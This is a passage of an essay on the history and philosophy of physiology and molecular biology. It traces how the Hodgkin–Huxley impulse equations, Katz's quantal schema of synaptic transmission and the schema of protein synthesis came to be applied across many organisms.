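One can read n as the share of certain membrane particles that are positioned to let potassium through. Particles move into that position at rate α<sub>n</sub> and out at rate β<sub>n</sub>, and both rates depend only on the voltage. When the voltage changes, n moves gradually towards a new steady value. The variable m plays the same role for sodium but changes much faster. The variable h falls when the voltage rises, which accounts for inactivation.

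In the records, potassium conductance rises only after a delay but starts to fall as soon as the voltage returns to rest. Raising n to the fourth power reproduces this asymmetry. When n rises from 0 towards 1, it reaches 0.39 after half its time constant, but n⁴ reaches only 0.02. When n falls from 1 towards 0, it drops to 0.61 in the same time, and n⁴ drops to 0.14. A fifth or sixth power might have matched the delay better, but Hodgkin and Huxley did not think the improvement was worth the extra complication.

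Together, the equations produce an impulse. When a stimulus raises the voltage, m rises within a fraction of a millisecond, and sodium enters and raises the voltage further. Then h falls, which shuts off the sodium current, while n rises and lets potassium out, which brings the voltage back down. For a few milliseconds afterwards, h is still low and n is still high, so a second stimulus has little effect.

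### A prediction of speed

Hodgkin and Huxley took all the constants for their equations from records in which they held the voltage fixed. They used no recordings of a travelling impulse, so predicting an impulse's speed was a real test of the equations.

In a travelling impulse, the current that reaches each patch of membrane depends on the impulse's speed, which Hodgkin and Huxley didn't know in advance. They guessed a speed and calculated the voltage step by step on a hand-cranked calculator. The calculated voltage went towards infinity in one direction if the guess was too slow and in the other if it was too fast. At the right speed, the voltage returned to its resting value at the end of the impulse. For a fibre 0.48 millimetres thick, whose internal resistance and capacitance they had measured, they calculated a speed of 18.8 metres per second. The speed they measured in the same fibre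 was 21.2 metres per second.

The predicted speed was 11% too low. This figure slightly understates the error in the equations, because the speed varies as the square root of the constant that Hodgkin and Huxley found by guessing, and that constant must have been about a fifth too low. Even so, they had not adjusted anything to improve the result. They pointed out that this would have been very hard, since they usually could not tell in advance how changing an equation would affect the solution.

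The equations passed other tests. The calculated threshold was about 6 millivolts above rest, and the measured one was about 8. Cole and Howard Curtis had found in 1939 that the membrane's conductance peaked at about 40 millisiemens per square centimetre during an impulse, and the calculated peaks ranged from 31 to 53. The equations also reproduced anode break, in which an axon fires after an experimenter stops holding its inside more negative than at rest. The extra negativity removes inactivation and lowers potassium conductance, so when the voltage returns to rest, more sodium enters than usual and less potassium leaves.

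Some results were wrong. The calculated impulse had too sharp a peak, which Hodgkin and Huxley traced to the fourth power in their equations. It also exchanged too much potassium with the surrounding fluid, which they could not satisfactorily explain.

These successes extended the model to new phenomena, but almost entirely in the same fibre. Hodgkin and Huxley had only indirect evidence for other tissues. Changing the sodium and potassium concentrations outside the cell had similar effects in many excitable tissues, so the basic mechanism might be the same. But action potentials differ so much in shape between tissues that some of the model's constants would have to be very different.

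### Frog, heart, sea slug, barnacle and alga

In 1964 Bernhard Frankenhaeuser and Huxley modelled the nerve fibres of the clawed frog *Xenopus*. A fatty sheath, myelin, insulates these fibres except at small gaps called nodes, where the membrane renews the impulse. They kept the squid model's separate sodium and potassium pathways and the same kind of gating variables, but refitted all the rates and used lower powers, m²h for sodium and n² for potassium. They also had to replace Ohm's law, because the current at the node was not proportional to the driving force, and they added a small, less ion-selective current. Mammalian nerve differs more from the squid axon. In 1979 Shing Yan Chiu, Murdoch Ritchie and colleagues found that the nodes of rabbit nerve have almost no potassium current, one of the two main currents in the squid model. Inactivation and the leak are enough to end the impulse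 there.

Heart muscle was a harder case because its action potential lasts hundreds of times longer, with a long plateau before the voltage falls. In 1962 Denis Noble adapted the equations to Purkinje fibres, which carry the beat through the heart. He kept the m³h form for sodium and split the potassium current in two. One part followed n⁴ but about a hundred times more slowly than in the squid, and the conductance of the other part fell when the voltage rose. His model produced a plateau and repeated action potentials without stimulation, as Purkinje fibres can. In the model, a small, lasting sodium current maintained the plateau. Later in the 1960s Harald Reuter found a calcium current in these fibres, and later modellers attributed much of the plateau to it. Noble had no voltage-clamp records from the heart to fit, and he could not tell from the model's good match to the overall shape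 of the action potential that a current was missing.

Sometimes the only structural change was an extra term. Levy, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, describes how Connor and Stevens extended the model to gastropod neurons in 1971 by adding a second potassium current, the A current, which switches on and then inactivates much as the squid's sodium current does. As the stimulus grows stronger, the squid model goes directly from not firing to firing rapidly. The A current temporarily holds back the rise in voltage between impulses, so a neuron can also fire slowly.

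In the giant muscle fibres of barnacles, calcium carries the current that sodium carries in the squid axon. Susumu Hagiwara and his colleagues showed in the 1960s that these fibres can fire without sodium, and that tetrodotoxin, the pufferfish poison that blocks the squid's sodium current, does not stop them. Catherine Morris and Harold Lecar published a model of the fibres in 1981. They kept the squid model's electrical circuit, in which one current raises the voltage and another lowers it, and still calculated each current as a conductance multiplied by a driving force. They replaced sodium with calcium, and dropped inactivation and the powers to which the squid model raises its gating variables.

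The freshwater alga *Chara*, a relative of land plants, has cells several centimetres long that fire action potentials lasting several seconds. The impulse starts when chloride leaves the cell. Chloride ions are negative, so their loss makes the inside less negative, as the entry of sodium does in the squid. Potassium then leaves and restores the voltage. Mary Beilby and Hans Coster fitted Hodgkin–Huxley-type equations to *Chara* in 1979. But a rise in calcium inside the cell, as well as voltage, helps to open the path for chloride, and the squid equations have no term for such a chemical step.

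All these cases share a fairly abstract mechanism, in which ions flow down their gradients through conductances that change with time, usually under the control of voltage, and the membrane stores the charge. This limits what a cell can do, because an ion can only push the voltage towards its own equilibrium potential. But a physiologist cannot work out from the mechanism alone which ions to expect in a new cell, how many currents there are or how fast they change. These have to be measured in that cell, and the Purkinje fibre shows how a modeller can go wrong without the measurements.

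### Finding the channels

Hodgkin and Huxley did not know what the ions passed through, so *Chara*, barnacle and squid might have had only the circuit diagram in common. According to *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist*, none of the 1952 papers referred to ion channels. In the 1960s Clay Armstrong and Bertil Hille argued that ions cross the membrane through protein pores with gates. Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, quotes Hille's recollection that at annual meetings of biophysicists, senior scientists would ask anyone who used the word "channel" to declare first that it implied nothing about mechanism.

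Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann supplied direct evidence in 1976 with the patch clamp. They pressed the tip of a glass pipette against a cell to isolate a patch of membrane small enough to contain only a few channels. Their first recordings were from frog muscle channels that respond to a chemical transmitter. Sigworth and Neher recorded single sodium channels in 1980. Each channel jumped at random between closed and open. Adding up several hundred recordings produced a smooth current that rose and fell like that of a whole cell, as Levy describes.

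The size of the currents also showed that ions go through pores. *Statistical field theory of the transmission of nerve impulses* gives an example of 6.6 picoamps, about 41 million ions a second, flowing through one channel. A carrier molecule that moved only a few ions across the membrane at a time would be far too slow.

Shosaku Numa's group in Kyoto cloned the first sodium channel gene in 1984, from the electric organ of the electric eel. The protein is a chain of about 1,800 amino acids with four similar sections. Each section has a segment with a positive charge at every third position, and this segment looked like the part that responds to voltage. The group then used the eel gene to find related genes in the rat brain. When they injected RNA made from the rat genes into frog eggs, the eggs built working sodium channels. In 1989 Walter Stühmer and colleagues removed some of the positive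 charges from a rat channel and found that its opening depended less steeply on voltage.

Cloning also showed that channels in very different cells were related. In 1987 biologists cloned a potassium channel from the *Shaker* gene of the fruit fly. Flies with a faulty copy lack an A current in their muscles, the kind that Connor and Stevens had added to the model for sea slugs. Four *Shaker* proteins join to form one channel, and each resembles one section of the sodium channel. In the same year Numa's group cloned a calcium channel from rabbit muscle that had four sections arranged like those of the sodium channel. So barnacle muscle, which uses calcium in place of sodium, relies on a channel from the same protein family. In 1952 the known resemblance among these cells was electrical. By the late 1980s biologists knew that the squid, frog, heart and barnacle also shared a type of molecule,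 and that the chloride current of the alga *Chara* did not come from it. The chloride channels of algae and plants belong to other families.

The proteins only partly matched the old gating terms. A potassium channel has four subunits that must all move before it opens, which fits n⁴. The match with m³h is poorer. A sodium channel has four voltage-sensing sections, and inactivation largely follows from activation, whereas the equations treat the two as independent. Hodgkin and Huxley had also estimated the charge on whatever moves in the membrane. Sodium conductance grew about 2.7 times for every 4 millivolts. With a single charge, that increase would take 25 millivolts, so they concluded that the moving part behaved as if it carried about six charges. Levy calls the estimate accurate, but later measurements gave about twelve charges per channel. Hodgkin and Huxley were still right that something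 with a large charge had to move.

### Did the equations explain anything?

Hodgkin and Huxley described a possible physical basis for their gating terms, in which potassium crosses the membrane where four particles have moved into place, and sodium crosses where three have moved into place and a fourth is not blocking the way. They wrote that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had in mind, since quite different equations would probably have fitted equally well. In the next paragraph, however, they called simple, voltage-dependent changes in permeability a sufficient explanation for the wide range of behaviour they had reproduced. Philosophers on each side of the later dispute have relied on one or other of these passages.

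Craver compares the Hodgkin-Huxley equations to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted where the planets would appear without explaining why they move. A physiologist could replace the equations for m, h and n with a table of measured values and get the same impulse, so the equations don't explain how the membrane changes its permeability. An explanation should also let us predict what would happen if we interfered with the parts, and for that we need to know about the channels. Craver's criticism is strongest for m, h and n, the gating terms. He accepts that physiologists already knew a good deal about ions and membranes, and that this background gave them a partial explanation, which he calls a sketch.

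If Craver is right, the spread of the equations is weak evidence that the cells share a mechanism, because equations with enough adjustable constants can fit cells that work in different ways. We could be confident of a common mechanism only once biologists had found related channels in the cells.

Levy thinks that Hodgkin and Huxley left out the molecular details on purpose, and that this was their achievement. He separates the question of how a single gate opens, which they could not answer, from the question of how the opening of many gates adds up to an impulse, which they did answer. They only needed to assume that the membrane contains many separate gates, each open or closed, and that each responds to the voltage independently of the others. If a piece of membrane has 10,000 sodium channels, each with a 20% chance of being open, about 2,000 will be open at any moment, give or take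 40, so the total current is smooth and predictable although each channel behaves randomly.

Hodgkin and Huxley had some evidence for this picture. They had begun their experiments with the idea that a negatively charged carrier brings sodium across the membrane. Such carriers should have produced a large outward current as they moved, just before the inward one, but Hodgkin and Huxley saw no sign of it. Warming the axon made sodium conductance rise much faster but hardly changed its maximum, as one would expect if warmth makes a fixed number of gates open sooner. Patch clamping confirmed the picture before anyone knew the structure of a channel.

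On Levy's view, the equations spread because they depend little on what the gates are made of. A new current needs only a new term, which is how Connor and Stevens extended the model. The dates support this view, since physiologists applied the model to the heart, the frog and the sea slug between 1962 and 1971, before anyone had recorded from a single channel. They could not have relied on knowledge of the molecules. Pence (2017), in *Potential Controversies*, also defends the model as causal and, in an important sense, explanatory. He argues that Craver and others have misread what Hodgkin and Huxley thought of it.

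Marcel Weber argues that the model's explanation comes from physical laws applied to the membrane. Craver (2008), in *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model*, replies that deriving a phenomenon from laws is not enough to explain it. Weber's view explains well why the circuit part of the model spread, because the Nernst equation applies to chloride in *Chara* as much as to sodium in a squid, whatever the proteins are. But the m³h term for sodium conductance does not follow from any law of physics, and even Ohm's law did not hold at the frog's node of Ranvier.

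Kenneth Schaffner calls the squid axon model an "emergent unifier". It unifies because a few equations cover many findings, and it is emergent because those equations describe the membrane as a whole and nobody derived them from its molecules. The model unifies by simplifying. If it spread to other cells for that reason, it should work wherever the same simplifications are good enough, even in cells with different mixtures of channels. It should fail where they are not, as in *Chara*, which has a calcium step.

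Levy has the better account of how the equations spread to other cells, and Weber can explain why the circuit applied more widely than the gating terms. But Craver is right about what physiologists could conclude when they applied the equations to a new cell. Noble's gates were as separate and independent as Levy requires, and his circuit obeyed the same physics as the squid's, but his model still gave sodium a role that belongs largely to calcium. Physiologists found this error only when they recorded the calcium current itself.

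## How did a frog nerve–muscle schema come to cover chemical synapses?

The impulse that Hodgkin and Huxley modelled stops where the axon ends. To affect another cell, the signal has to cross a synapse, the junction between a nerve cell and the nerve, muscle or gland cell that it acts on. Most synapses are chemical, and the schema for them has five stages:

impulse arrives → calcium enters the nerve ending → packets of transmitter come out → transmitter binds to receptors → the next cell's voltage changes

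Bernard Katz and his colleagues at University College London worked out most of the first three stages between about 1950 and 1970, mainly on frog muscle. Biologists now apply the schema to synapses throughout the animal kingdom. The order of events carried over well, but the statistics Katz used to show that transmitter is released in packets often failed at other synapses, and the last two stages turned out to have a second, slower version.

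### Chemical or electrical?

In 1921 the pharmacologist Otto Loewi stimulated the nerves of a frog's heart, collected the fluid around the heart and applied it to a second heart. *Motor Endplate*, a history of research on the nerve–muscle junction, recounts that the second heart behaved as if its own nerves had been stimulated. In 1934 Henry Dale and Wilhelm Feldberg found that the nerves of skeletal muscle release the chemical acetylcholine.

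Many physiologists accepted chemical transmission for the heart, which responds slowly, but doubted it for faster synapses. John Eccles, the most prominent of them, thought that current from the nerve ending flowed directly into the next cell. A signal crosses from nerve to muscle in about a millisecond, which seemed too little time for a chemical to diffuse across the gap, partly because the gap looked wider than it was. According to *Circuits and Synapses*, silver stains suggested a gap of about 1 micrometre because they did not colour the whole nerve ending, and electron microscopes later showed a gap 30 to 50 times narrower. Diffusion time grows with the square of the distance, so molecules cross a gap 40 times narrower in about 1/1,600 of the time.

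Eccles changed his mind in 1951, before anyone had those pictures. Working in New Zealand with Lawrence Brock and John Coombs, he pushed a fine glass electrode into motor neurons, the cells that drive the muscles, in a cat's spinal cord. His electrical theory of inhibition, the process by which one nerve cell keeps another from firing, predicted that the inside of the motor neuron would become less negative during inhibition. Instead, they recorded it becoming more negative. Eccles concluded that a chemical transmitter was responsible, and soon extended this conclusion to excitation in the spinal cord.

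The recordings refuted his own theory of inhibition. They were weaker evidence against electrical transmission in general, because a different arrangement of cells could drive the current in the opposite direction. In 1963 Taro Furukawa and Edwin Furshpan found such an arrangement in goldfish.

### Packets

Paul Fatt and Katz were recording from the end plate of frog muscle, the patch of muscle fibre beneath the nerve ending. *Bernard Katz, quantal transmitter release and the foundations of presynaptic physiology* (Augustine and Kasai, 2006) describes the end plate as an accessible synapse on which physiologists had already established some basic principles. Fatt and Katz saw small voltage changes there even when nobody was stimulating the nerve, and described them in 1952. Katz called them "quite unexpected" in his Nobel lecture, *On the quantal mechanism of neural transmitter release* (1970).

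Each of these miniature potentials was only about 0.5 millivolts high, whereas an impulse often produces more than 50. They had the same sharp rise and slow decline as the full response, and they came at random. The review chapter *Junctional Transmission II. Presynaptic Mechanisms* reproduces a series in which the average interval was 221 milliseconds. If each event is independent of the last, about 36% of the intervals should be shorter than 100 milliseconds, and the whole distribution was close to the one expected for independent events.

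A miniature potential had to come from many molecules of acetylcholine. When experimenters applied acetylcholine from a pipette, the muscle's response grew smoothly with the dose, as NeuroWiki's *Synaptic Physiology II* explains, so the fixed step did not come from the muscle. Katz and Ricardo Miledi later measured the extra electrical noise that a steady dose produced. They estimated that the smallest response, presumably the opening of one channel, was a fraction of a microvolt, about a thousandth of a miniature potential. In 1970 Katz could still only put the number of molecules in a packet between 1,000 and 100,000.

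Katz's quantal hypothesis was that an impulse briefly raises the probability of the same release events that happen at rest, so that a few hundred packets come out within a millisecond instead of about one a second. This is hard to test at a normal end plate, because one packet more or less among hundreds makes no visible difference.

In *Quantal components of the end-plate potential* (1954), Del Castillo and Katz therefore reduced the number of packets released. They put a frog toe muscle in fluid whose calcium and magnesium levels weakened the response, since low calcium and high magnesium both hinder release. They usually added prostigmine, a drug that enlarges the response to each packet without changing how many are released. Impulses now produced responses about one, two or three times the size of a miniature potential, and sometimes no response.

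Suppose a nerve ending has n units, each of which releases a packet with probability p. If n is large and p is small, the number of packets per impulse follows the Poisson distribution, which depends only on the average, m = np. The probability of exactly k packets is:

P(k) = m<sup>k</sup> e<sup>−m</sup> / k!

This gives two separate ways to find m. One is to divide the average response by the average miniature potential. The other is to count failures, the impulses that release nothing, because P(0) = e<sup>−m</sup>. Del Castillo and Katz found that the two estimates agreed.

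Their method was better at showing that packets exist than at counting the sites that release them. *Identifiability of a Binomial Synapse* refits 328 of the old frog responses and finds that a model with packets fits much better than a single bell curve. The best fit has 42 release sites (n), each with a release probability (p) of 0.013. With these values, the exact binomial formula predicts failures in 57.7% of trials, and the Poisson formula predicts 57.9%. Very different values of n and p with the same product would look almost the same.

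### From frog to cat

Ian Boyd and Robert Martin tested the hypothesis on a mammal in 1956. They used the tenuissimus, a thin muscle in the cat's hind leg, in fluid with 12.5 millimolar magnesium. In the example that textbooks usually give, the miniature potentials averaged 0.4 millivolts and the responses to 198 impulses averaged about 0.93, so m was 2.33. The expected number of failures is:

198 × e<sup>−2.33</sup> = 198 × 0.097 ≈ 19

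Boyd and Martin recorded no response 18 times. The formula also predicts about 45 responses to a single packet, 52 to two packets and 41 to three. Packets vary a little in size, so the responses to each number of packets form a bell curve. Boyd and Martin calculated these curves from the miniature potentials, assuming that responses to k packets have k times the mean and k times the variance of the miniature potentials. The recorded responses peaked, as calculated, at one, two, three and four times the average miniature potential.

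The near-perfect match between the predicted and observed number of failures was partly luck, since chance would often change the count by about four in either direction. In a blog post that simulates the experiment, Frye (2017) matched the data well by eye with an average of 2.25, which predicts 21 failures. The peaks are better evidence, because their positions are predicted from potentials recorded without any impulse. If transmitter flowed out continuously, we would have no reason to expect peaks.

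Elmqvist and Quastel (1965), in *A quantitative study of end-plate potentials in isolated human muscle*, soon extended the method to muscle taken from between the ribs of patients having chest surgery. By 1970 Katz could also report miniature potentials in the brain and spinal cord and at synapses that use transmitters other than acetylcholine. He thought they might occur at all chemical synapses.

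### Calcium

The early experiments used calcium mainly to turn release up or down. Katz and Miledi made its entry a stage of the schema. They bathed frog muscle in calcium-free fluid and applied calcium from a pipette to one spot on the nerve ending. Without calcium, impulses reached the ending but released nothing in six trials. With a little calcium, packets came out in three of six trials, and with more calcium, in five of six. Release stopped when they shut off the calcium. Kandel notes in *Synaptic Transmission III* that timing also matters, since calcium that arrives just after the ending depolarises has no effect.

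In 1967, Frederick Dodge and Rami Rahamimoff measured how steeply the frog's response depends on calcium. At low concentrations, the response grew roughly as the 3.9th power of the calcium concentration, so doubling the calcium multiplied the response by about 15. They inferred that about four calcium ions have to act together to release a packet.

Frog nerve endings are too small for an electrode, so nobody could control the voltage inside them. The squid's giant synapse, where another nerve cell excites the giant axon, was large enough for Katz and Miledi to put electrodes on both sides. They blocked the sodium and potassium channels with drugs and depolarised the nerve ending with injected current. The ending still released transmitter, so release needed the rise in voltage but not the sodium and potassium currents of the impulse.

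In their most telling experiment, Katz and Miledi applied a very large voltage pulse to the nerve ending. If calcium enters through channels that open when the voltage rises, such a pulse should open the channels but bring the ending near calcium's equilibrium potential, where hardly any calcium flows in. Release should then fail during the pulse and begin when it ends, as calcium rushes in through channels that have not yet closed. They observed this pattern. If the voltage triggered release directly, a larger pulse should have caused more release while it lasted. Other researchers later injected aequorin, a protein that glows when it binds calcium, and saw the calcium level inside the ending rise when the calcium explanation predicted it would.

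By 1970 the schema combined results from several animals, and nobody had seen all its stages in one synapse. The evidence for packets came from the frog, and the best evidence for calcium entry came from the squid. Biochemists had used the electric organ of *Torpedo*, a kind of ray, to show that most of the acetylcholine in a nerve ending sits in vesicles, tiny bags of membrane. Katz considered himself on "reasonably firm ground" up to and including the entry of calcium. He thought it was a very strong hypothesis that vesicles then fuse with the cell membrane and release their contents.

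In 1979 John Heuser, Thomas Reese and colleagues froze frog muscle a few milliseconds after stimulating its nerve. Under the electron microscope, they counted about as many vesicles opening at the nerve's surface as packets received by the muscle. In the 1990s physiologists began to record from both sides of the calyx of Held, a giant synapse in the rat's hearing pathway, which let them study calcium entry and release together in a mammal's brain.

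### Where the Poisson formula failed

Del Castillo and Katz had made p small by depriving the nerve ending of calcium. A synapse in the brain may have only a few release sites, each quite likely to release a packet. The number of packets then follows the binomial distribution, which also applies when n is small:

P(k) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] p<sup>k</sup> (1 − p)<sup>n−k</sup>

In a worked example from MIT OpenCourseWare, ten vesicles each have a 20% chance of release, so the mean number released, m, is 2. The true failure rate is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 10.7%, while the Poisson formula gives 13.5%. Someone who used the Poisson formula after counting 107 failures in 1,000 trials would estimate m as 2.23. The responses would also vary less than the formula predicts, because the variance is np(1 − p) rather than np.

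Motoo Kuno found in 1964 that the signals from some single nerve fibres to a cat's motor neurons seemed to follow the Poisson formula. At other connections the responses fluctuated much less. Katz saw that the smaller fluctuations could mean either many packets or a few with a high probability of release.

Experiments on crayfish muscle showed that the difference did not depend on whether a synapse was in a muscle or in the brain. Cooling the muscle spreads out the release of packets, so Johnson and Wernig could count them one by one. The binomial formula fitted at every level of release, but the Poisson formula failed once p exceeded about 0.2. The Poisson formula had worked in the frog because of what the experimenters did to the nerve, and they could make it work or fail within a single preparation.

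A good binomial fit does not show what n and p stand for. The memoir *Old innovations and shifted paradigms in cellular neuroscience* recalls that physiologists took n to be the number of available vesicles or of places where they can fuse. *Change of statistical parameters of transmitter release during various kinetic tests* (1979) reports a good fit in the rat's diaphragm, with n between 45 and 53 and p between 0.82 and 0.90. But p can also be estimated from how fast the response shrinks during a rapid burst of impulses, as the nerve ending uses up its supply. This method gave values from 0.031 to 0.054, more than ten times lower, so the two estimates cannot both be the chance that a given vesicle is released.

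In 1981, Henri Korn, Donald Faber and colleagues found a way to check what n represented. They recorded the inhibition of a large neuron in the goldfish, filled the inhibiting cell with a stain and counted its endings on that neuron. The count matched the n of their binomial fit, so at least in these fish, n represented the number of endings visible under a microscope.

With the binomial formula, physiologists kept the old schema's claim that transmitter is released in packets, but dropped the assumption that there are always many units, each with a low probability of release. The Poisson formula is still a good approximation where those conditions hold.

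### Yeast and toxins

Katz knew that gland cells release hormones by fusing vesicles with the cell surface, a process called exocytosis. Biologists showed how much machinery hormone release and neurotransmitter release share partly by studying baker's yeast, which has no nerves.

In 1979 Peter Novick and Randy Schekman, at Berkeley, began to isolate yeast mutants that secrete proteins normally at a moderate temperature but stop when warmed. By the next year they had identified 23 genes needed for secretion. Some of the mutants filled up with vesicles that could not fuse. Meanwhile, James Rothman's group was studying transport between membrane compartments in extracts of mammalian cells. The chemical N-ethylmaleimide stopped this transport, and in 1988 the group purified NSF, the protein that the chemical disables.

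Rothman's group connected the two lines of work in 1989, when it found that NSF closely resembles the product of *SEC18*, one of Schekman's genes. The yeast protein could also replace NSF in the mammalian extract. This was stronger evidence of a shared function than the similar sequences, because related proteins can have different functions.

In 1993 Rothman's group used NSF and its partner proteins to isolate the proteins that bind to them from an extract of cow brain. They found synaptobrevin, which sits on vesicles, and two proteins from the nerve ending's outer membrane, syntaxin and SNAP-25. Neuroscientists already knew all three from synapses but were unsure what they did. These proteins, now called SNAREs, wind around one another and pull the vesicle against the outer membrane until the two fuse. Yeast has counterparts of all three.

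The bait experiment showed only which proteins bind together, and the evidence that synapses need them came from bacterial toxins. Researchers had long known that tetanus and botulinum toxins stop the release of transmitter. In 1992 and 1993 the groups of Cesare Montecucco, Reinhard Jahn and others found that these toxins are enzymes that cut SNARE proteins. Tetanus toxin and several forms of botulinum toxin cut synaptobrevin. Other forms of botulinum toxin cut SNAP-25, and one of these also cuts syntaxin. Cutting any one of the three proteins is enough to block release.

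Yeast also helped correct the account of the synapse. Rothman had first supposed that NSF drives fusion. Experiments on yeast vacuoles, another kind of membrane compartment, showed that the yeast counterpart of NSF acts before fusion, pulling used SNARE proteins apart so that they can work again.

The comparison with yeast explains how vesicles fuse, but not why they do so within a millisecond of an impulse. Yeast secretes steadily, without needing an impulse to let in calcium. Nerve endings have an additional protein, synaptotagmin, which binds calcium and triggers fusion. In 1994 Thomas Südhof's group and colleagues found that neurons from mice lacking the main form of this protein lose most of their fast release but keep a slower kind. The fusion stage of the schema therefore applies to secretion in general, while the fast calcium trigger applies to a narrower range of cells.

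### Electrical synapses and slow receptors

Eccles's old view turned out to be right about some synapses. In 1959 Edwin Furshpan and David Potter, working in Katz's department, recorded from both sides of a synapse between a giant axon and a motor axon in the crayfish. The second cell responded after about a tenth of a millisecond, whereas the delay at the frog's end plate is at least half a millisecond at 17.5 °C and ten times longer near freezing. When they injected current into one cell, it also flowed into the other, though easily in only one direction. Biologists later found channels that join cells directly at electrical synapses, including many in the brains of mammals.

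Physiologists gave electrical synapses a separate schema. Machamer and colleagues describe chemical transmission abstractly as turning an electrical signal into a chemical one and back. An electrical synapse does neither, so nothing in it fills the roles of calcium, vesicles or receptors. A description that covered both kinds of synapse would have to be about as vague as "a template leads to a product". Physiologists kept the chemical schema as it was but stopped expecting it to hold at every synapse.

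Slow receptors required a smaller addition to the schema. At the frog's end plate, the receptor is itself a channel, which opens when acetylcholine binds. The heart's acetylcholine receptor instead activates another protein inside the cell, which then opens potassium channels and slows the heartbeat. Loewi had therefore demonstrated chemical transmission at a synapse that works differently from the one Katz studied. Other slow receptors act through longer chains of reactions, and their effects can last for minutes.

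Biologists kept the account of release and added a second account of what happens from the receptor onwards. As a result, they can't predict from acetylcholine release alone whether a nerve will excite or inhibit a new tissue, because acetylcholine excites skeletal muscle but inhibits the heart. A few signals, such as the gas nitric oxide, also need a separate account of release. Cells make nitric oxide as needed, and it diffuses out through the membrane without a vesicle.

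### What is a packet?

The current disputes concern the release stage. *Fusion Pores as Regulators of Quantal Size and Cellular Physiology* explains that Katz and his colleagues assumed a vesicle holds a fixed amount of transmitter and releases all of it. The first assumption does not always hold. *Presynaptic Molecular Determinants of Quantal Size* (Takamori, 2016) reviews evidence that conditions in the nerve ending can change how much transmitter a vesicle contains. At the calyx of Held, for example, physiologists changed the size of the response to a single vesicle by loading the nerve ending with transmitter.

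Biologists still disagree about whether vesicles always empty completely. Heuser and Reese thought that a vesicle flattens into the outer membrane, and that the cell later takes membrane back in to make new vesicles. In the 1970s, Bruno Ceccarelli and his colleagues proposed that a vesicle can open a small pore, let transmitter out and close again, a process others later named "kiss-and-run". Good evidence for partial emptying comes from gland cells with large vesicles, where an electrode beside the cell can measure what comes out. Synaptic vesicles are much smaller, and it is less clear how often they empty only partially.

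Researchers are also unsure how many vesicles a single site can release at once. The binomial formula usually assumes at most one per impulse, but *A Practical Guide to Using CV Analysis for Determining the Locus of Synaptic Plasticity* cites many reports of sites releasing more than one. If a site can release two, n is no longer the number of sites, and an experimenter who assumes it is will misjudge p as well.

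## How did the schema for protein synthesis become nearly universal?

The enzymes, channels and receptors of the last three sections are all proteins, and yeast, squid, frogs and *E. coli* make them in nearly the same way. Biologists worked out this mechanism between about 1953 and 1966 by studying rat liver, bacteria and the viruses that infect bacteria. They tested how general it was by checking whether parts from one species worked with parts from another. Most exceptions they have found since add a step or change one part, but leave the rest of the schema unchanged.

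### From gene to protein

Ribosomes read an RNA copy of a gene, called messenger RNA, in groups of three bases called codons. Transfer RNAs, which are roughly 80 bases long, each carry an amino acid at one end and have three bases elsewhere, the anticodon, that pair with a codon. When the ribosome reaches the codon GAG in the beta-globin messenger RNA, a transfer RNA carrying glutamate pairs with it through the anticodon CUC. The ribosome joins the glutamate to the growing protein chain and moves on to the next codon. The codon AUG usually marks the start of the protein. In most organisms, UAA, UAG and UGA mark the end because no transfer RNA matches them. Instead, a protein binds there and makes the ribosome release the chain.

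Enzymes, not the ribosome, match glutamate to the codon GAG. They do this before the ribosome is involved, by attaching each amino acid only to the right transfer RNAs. Most cells have about twenty such enzymes, one for each amino acid. The genetic code, the table of 64 codons and their meanings, results from these pairings.

### Working from both ends

In *Strategies in the interfield discovery of the mechanism of protein synthesis*, Darden and Craver (2002) describe how researchers in two fields worked out this mechanism. The biochemists started from the finished protein. They knew that strong bonds hold its amino acids together and that forming such bonds takes energy, so they looked for a high-energy form of the amino acids that existed just before the bonds formed. At Massachusetts General Hospital, Mahlon Hoagland and Paul Zamecnik found this form using rat liver extracts and amino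 acids labelled with radioactive carbon. In the following years, they found that the amino acids then became attached to a small RNA. When they added this RNA, carrying labelled amino acids, to ribosomes, the label moved into protein.

The molecular biologists started from the gene. Francis Crick could not see how a strand of RNA would recognise amino acids directly, since some of them differ only in the shape of an oily side chain. In 1955 he suggested that an enzyme joins each amino acid to a small adaptor, which then pairs with the RNA. Hoagland and Zamecnik did not know of this idea when they found their small RNA, now called transfer RNA. It was much larger than the adaptor Crick had imagined, but it had the function he had proposed.

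The other missing part was the messenger. Researchers had supposed that each ribosome contained the RNA for one protein. In his Nobel lecture, the American biochemist Marshall Nirenberg recalled contrary evidence that bacteria infected with a virus rapidly made and destroyed a kind of RNA whose composition resembled the virus's DNA rather than their own. In 1961 Sydney Brenner, François Jacob and Matthew Meselson grew *E. coli* on heavy isotopes, which made its ribosomes heavy, then infected it and moved it to a medium with ordinary isotopes. If the virus needed its own ribosomes, its RNA should have appeared in new, light ones. They found the RNA on the old, heavy ribosomes. Ribosomes were therefore general-purpose, and the instructions for each protein came from a separate, short-lived RNA.

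Darden (2002), in *Strategies for Discovering Mechanisms*, calls the two approaches backward and forward chaining. She presents them as strategies that scientists could have used, whether or not they did. The actual discovery also involved some luck. Darden notes that the biochemists had no role for RNA in their scheme of reactions, and that nothing in their reasoning from protein back to free amino acids suggested one. They found RNA's role because the radioactive label turned up in the RNA.

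The combined schema relied on evidence for transfer RNA from rats and evidence for the messenger from infected bacteria, so anyone who drew both in one diagram was assuming that rats and bacteria make protein in the same way. Biochemists who switched from one organism to another provided some support for this assumption. For example, Nathans and Lipmann had studied the last steps of protein synthesis in rat liver and went on to study them with ribosomes from *E. coli* in *Amino Acid Transfer from Aminoacyl-Ribonucleic Acids to Protein on Ribosomes* (1961).

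### Why three bases?

Biologists talked of a genetic code before they knew any of it. In the 1950s, they used the term for sketches of how nucleic acids might put amino acids in order (Stegmann, 2016, *‘Genetic Coding’ Reconsidered*). Some properties of the code followed from arithmetic. Proteins contain 20 common amino acids and RNA has 4 bases, so codons of two bases would give too few combinations (4² = 16), while codons of three give enough (4³ = 64).

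This argument sets only a minimum codon length, and it assumes that all codons have the same length. It does not rule out codons of four or six bases, or codons that overlap. In an overlapping code, the bases ABCD would contain the codons ABC and BCD, and most bases would belong to three codons. In 1957 Brenner showed that such a code could not produce all the pairs of neighbouring amino acids known from proteins. But his proteins came from several species, so the argument worked only if they all used the same code. Experiments on tobacco mosaic virus did not depend on this assumption. When chemists altered single bases in the virus's RNA, usually only one amino acid changed, whereas an overlapping code should have led to changes in three neighbouring amino acids.

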